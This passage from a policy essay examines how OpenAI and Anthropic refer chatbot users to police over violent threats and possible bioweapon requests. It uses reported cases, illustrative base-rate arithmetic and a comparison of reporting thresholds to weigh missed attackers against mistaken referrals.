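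OpenAI also gave itself some milder options in October. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". OpenAI can stop trying to separate good reasons from bad ones on that subject because a historian loses little from a vaguer answer, whereas a reporting rule that ignored people's reasons would send the police to the historian's home.

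### What became of Anthropic's referrals

Several of Anthropic's referrals are easier to follow because police records describe them. On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office and, the next day, that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a review team read them and the company told law enforcement, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a felony charge under a Florida law on written threats of mass violence. The court set her arraignment for 2 November.

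The woman told investigators that she used AI like a diary. According to local reporting cited in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), Anthropic had judged the threat credible. Both could be true, since people write violent things in diaries and a few of them mean it. A conviction wouldn't show whether she would have carried out the threat, because the law punishes the threat itself.

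Anthropic also made at least nine reports to the San Francisco police in 2026 about threats to its own staff and offices. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or with customer support, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarises police records that another local outlet reviewed. In all five cases the company gave the police information that identified the user. Three of them ended in quite different ways:

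- In June, a man in Oklahoma who was angry about a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic employee ran a background check, found a history of violence and considered the threat credible, although the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man later said Anthropic had been right to report him, and he still uses Claude.
- In July, a user told Claude that they would bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic reported this the next day. The analyst who spoke to the police did not find the threat credible, since no attack had happened.
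- In August, a user wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei, the chief executive, "in his sights". He told a reporter that he had been joking. By 4 September the police had not arrested him.

Anthropic evidently reports some threats that its staff doubt, at least when the company is the target. This may be sensible, because a report also creates a record in case the person threatens someone again. But five threats against Anthropic are little evidence of how it treats threats against strangers, and the Florida case is only one example.

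The reports were also slow for threats that sounded urgent. The August user wrote on a Friday and Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday, so if he had meant it, he would have had the whole weekend to act (Brinsa, 2026, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*). The police did not receive transcripts of that conversation either, Common Dreams reported, so they had to rely on Anthropic's account of what he meant. A reporting duty would need to specify how much of a conversation the company sends. Seeing more of the chat helps police judge a threat, but it also reveals more of the user's private life.

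Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. The policy doesn't specify when the company will do so. Brinsa found no published threshold for either the August referral or the Florida one. It is unclear how many of Anthropic's known referrals concerned biology, and the ones described here involved guns or explosives.

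### The scientists Anthropic could not judge

It is much harder to judge whether a user is dangerous when they haven't made a threat, as the five biology cases that Anthropic published in September show. Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases, but described sharing its findings with government authorities only in the one involving research for a military institute. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* quotes the statement from that case, but gives the impression that Anthropic shared its findings in all five.

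Anthropic's investigators concluded that in highly technical dual-use work it is "not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user", even with much more evidence than a few suspicious questions. In the bird-flu case they had thousands of messages from several weeks of work. In other cases they knew that the research had state support, or that a user had asked Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin vague in progress reports. If specialists can't reliably judge intent with that much evidence, a reviewer who has only twenty questions about a pathogen has little chance of doing so.

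Sometimes even the user doesn't know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If a chatbot had asked one of those researchers why they wanted to know about a virus, even an honest answer would have given it the wrong idea of what the work was for.

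Users who openly state a plan to kill people are easier to recognise, but Anthropic considers such openness a sign that the user is not very sophisticated. Companies may therefore be best at spotting the people who are least able to make a biological weapon. Spotting them is still useful for preventing shootings and some poisonings, which require much less skill.

The company may not know who the user is, either. The account behind the poxvirus grant application belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A referral would have led the police to the reseller, who might not have known which customer wrote which request. Some of the virologists in the military case used Claude through a service that kept no data, so there was little for a reviewer to read.

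### Why most referrals could be mistaken

Even a very accurate system will flag mostly the wrong people if the people it looks for are rare enough. The following illustration uses ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, but every other number is invented.

Suppose 120 of those users are planning an attack. A filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 108 attackers and about 1.2 million innocent people. Reviewers then clear 99.9% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the real attackers, which leaves about 97 attackers and 1,200 innocent people. The share of referrals that are right is:

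97 / (97 + 1,200) ≈ 7%

The other 23 attackers go unnoticed. The reviewers in this example are also implausibly good. At five minutes per case, reading 1.2 million cases would take 100,000 hours, or a week's work for 2,500 people. If the reviewers cleared only 99% of the false alarms, they would refer 12,000 innocent users, and fewer than 1% of the users they referred would be attackers.

A system with a 7% success rate may still be worthwhile. At 1,200 new mistakes a week, it would make about 62,000 a year. By the earlier estimate, a reporting duty is worthwhile with up to about 175,000 mistaken reports a year if chatbots add a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, but only up to 1,750 if the added chance is one in a million. Whether the system is worthwhile therefore depends on a risk that nobody can measure well, since 62,000 mistakes is well under the first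 limit but far over the second.

OpenAI referred about 15 cases a week, so its process must be far more selective than the imaginary system. It may therefore wrongly refer few people, but it may also miss many more dangerous people.

The obvious improvement is to look only at people who ask repeated, specific questions about weapons. Suppose there are 100,000 of them, including 60 of the 120 attackers. The other 60 asked too little to stand out. The filter and the reviewers would probably be less accurate with this group than before, because the innocent people in it are the ones who most resemble attackers. If their accuracy didn't drop, nearly every referral would be right. The last column of the table supposes that it does drop, with the filter wrongly flagging 10% of the innocent people and reviewers clearing only 95% of those false alarms.

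| | All users | Repeated weapon questions, same accuracy | Repeated weapon questions, lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1.2 billion | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Attackers among them | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Attackers referred | 97 | 49 | 49 |
| Innocent people referred | 1,200 | Fewer than 1 | 500 |
| Share of referrals that are right | 7% | Over 99% | 9% |
| Attackers missed, out of 120 | 23 | 71 | 71 |

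Narrowing the search spares hundreds of innocent people, even in the last column, but it barely makes a given referral more likely to be correct, and it misses about three times as many attackers. Its success depends on how well reviewers can tell a virologist from a poisoner when both ask detailed questions. Anthropic's five cases suggest that they often can't. A stated threat helps reviewers much more, because virologists rarely write that they intend to kill someone.

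### Why "imminent" suits a biological plot badly

Supporters of a reporting duty point out that a months-long plot is seldom imminent when the user first asks for help. It also doesn't look very credible at that point. Only about one in twenty beginners completed the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial, so a reviewer could reasonably expect a novice's plan to fail. By the time an attack is both imminent and credible, the person may have no more questions for a chatbot.

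OpenAI's flexible criteria solve only part of this problem. They let staff refer a user who hides the date of an attack if there may be an imminent risk, but they don't clearly cover a user who says he will need until next summer. Anthropic's policy doesn't require the harm to be imminent, so it could cover serious harm that is months away, but the company hasn't explained how it would treat a slow plot.

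Replacing "imminent" with "serious" would let companies refer such a user earlier. They would also refer more people who would have lost interest, because someone with months of work ahead has many chances to give up. The police could allow for this by responding less forcefully. A distant threat to poison a relative might justify a conversation and a check of police records, while a threat to shoot people tonight might justify an armed response.

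### Four possible thresholds

A company could report users because of what they ask about, what they say they intend, how they behave over time, or what they do outside the conversation. Each criterion misses different attackers and flags different innocent people.

| Threshold | Attackers it misses | Innocent people it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Topic: a request for dangerous biological detail | Those who ask only ordinary-looking questions or use another source | Researchers, students, novelists and safety testers |
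| Stated intent to harm someone | Those who never mention a purpose | Novelists, people who are joking or venting, and testers who pose as attackers; few researchers or students |
| Pattern over time | Those who need only one answer, or use several services | Researchers and testers above all; some novelists and students with long projects |
| First concrete act, together with a dangerous request | Those who keep quiet about it or already have the material | Researchers who buy supplies for their work, and some students; few novelists or testers |

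A reporting threshold based on topic alone would have made OpenAI report most of the hundreds of users in the Wall Street Journal's investigation, though the public accounts mention only one who wrote about wanting to kill anybody. This threshold is easy to apply because software can recognise a subject much more reliably than a motive. It is a good rule for blocking answers, but a bad one for calling the police because it doesn't separate users who intend harm from those who don't.

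A rule based on stated intent would have covered that user, the Florida woman and the man who said he was joking about the rifle. A murderer in a user's novel may also announce plans, but the surrounding conversation usually contains characters and chapters. An attacker could invent those too, so a reviewer who always accepted fiction as an excuse would create an easy way round the rule. Testers may also type pretend threats. Companies can keep a list of the testers they hire, but independent testers would have to register or risk a police visit.

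A pattern over time is often more revealing than a single message, and OpenAI's reviewers already look for one. But conscientious researchers show the same kind of pattern, because their work requires them to return to the same subject for weeks. SecureBio's testers put BioTIER's 249 most dangerous questions to each model ten times. They would look more dangerous than almost any real poisoner if judged only by the pattern of their questions. A pattern by itself is therefore a poor reason for a referral, but a company can sensibly use one to decide whose conversations its staff should read, since a mistake there takes up a reviewer's time and intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy.

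The first concrete act, such as a purchase, is the best evidence that someone has moved beyond talking, but an AI company rarely sees it. The Florida woman mentioned her new gun, but Anthropic had no way to know whether the gun existed. Suppliers see purchases but not the buyer's conversations. A clearing house that received reports from AI companies and suppliers could connect a threat on ChatGPT with a suspicious DNA order if both companies knew the person's real name. It would still miss a scientist who already had a pathogen in the laboratory freezer and never told a chatbot about the plan to use it.

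The comparison therefore supports using the same threshold as the laws on threats to life, which is either a stated intention to harm someone or a dangerous request together with a concrete act. A threshold low enough to catch a careful, skilled attacker would mean reporting people whom even Anthropic's investigators could not identify as dangerous.

### The data that would settle the matter

OpenAI could answer much of this in its first Community Safety Report, and Anthropic could publish the same figures. The most useful would be:

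- how many users the software flagged, the staff reviewed and the company referred, with biology and poisons counted separately
- how many of the referred users had stated a threat, mentioned a concrete act or only asked questions
- what the police found in each case, including how often they found nothing
- how long each referral took
- how many people later attacked someone after the company had dismissed their case or failed to flag them.

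For threats in general, a few months of outcomes would be enough to learn a lot. If the police followed up 200 referrals and found a real plan in 15, the true success rate would probably lie between about 5% and 12%, which would rule out a system that is nearly always or almost never right. Some outcomes would stay ambiguous, because a person may drop a plan after the police visit, and then nobody can tell whether the referral was a mistake.

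Companies would need far longer to learn from biological cases, because these are so rare. If 1% of OpenAI's referrals concerned biological weapons, there would be about two a quarter, and fewer than a hundred outcomes in a decade. Even if companies pooled their cases, they would still have little to learn from.

A blind test would be quicker. Independent specialists could write realistic conversations as virologists, students, novelists and would-be attackers, and mix them into the cases a company's reviewers normally read. The test would measure how many of the attackers the reviewers caught and how many of the others they would have reported, but not whether a real person would carry out a plan. If reviewers regularly confused the attackers with the virologists, a duty to report people for biological questions alone would fail, however carefully a legislature worded it.
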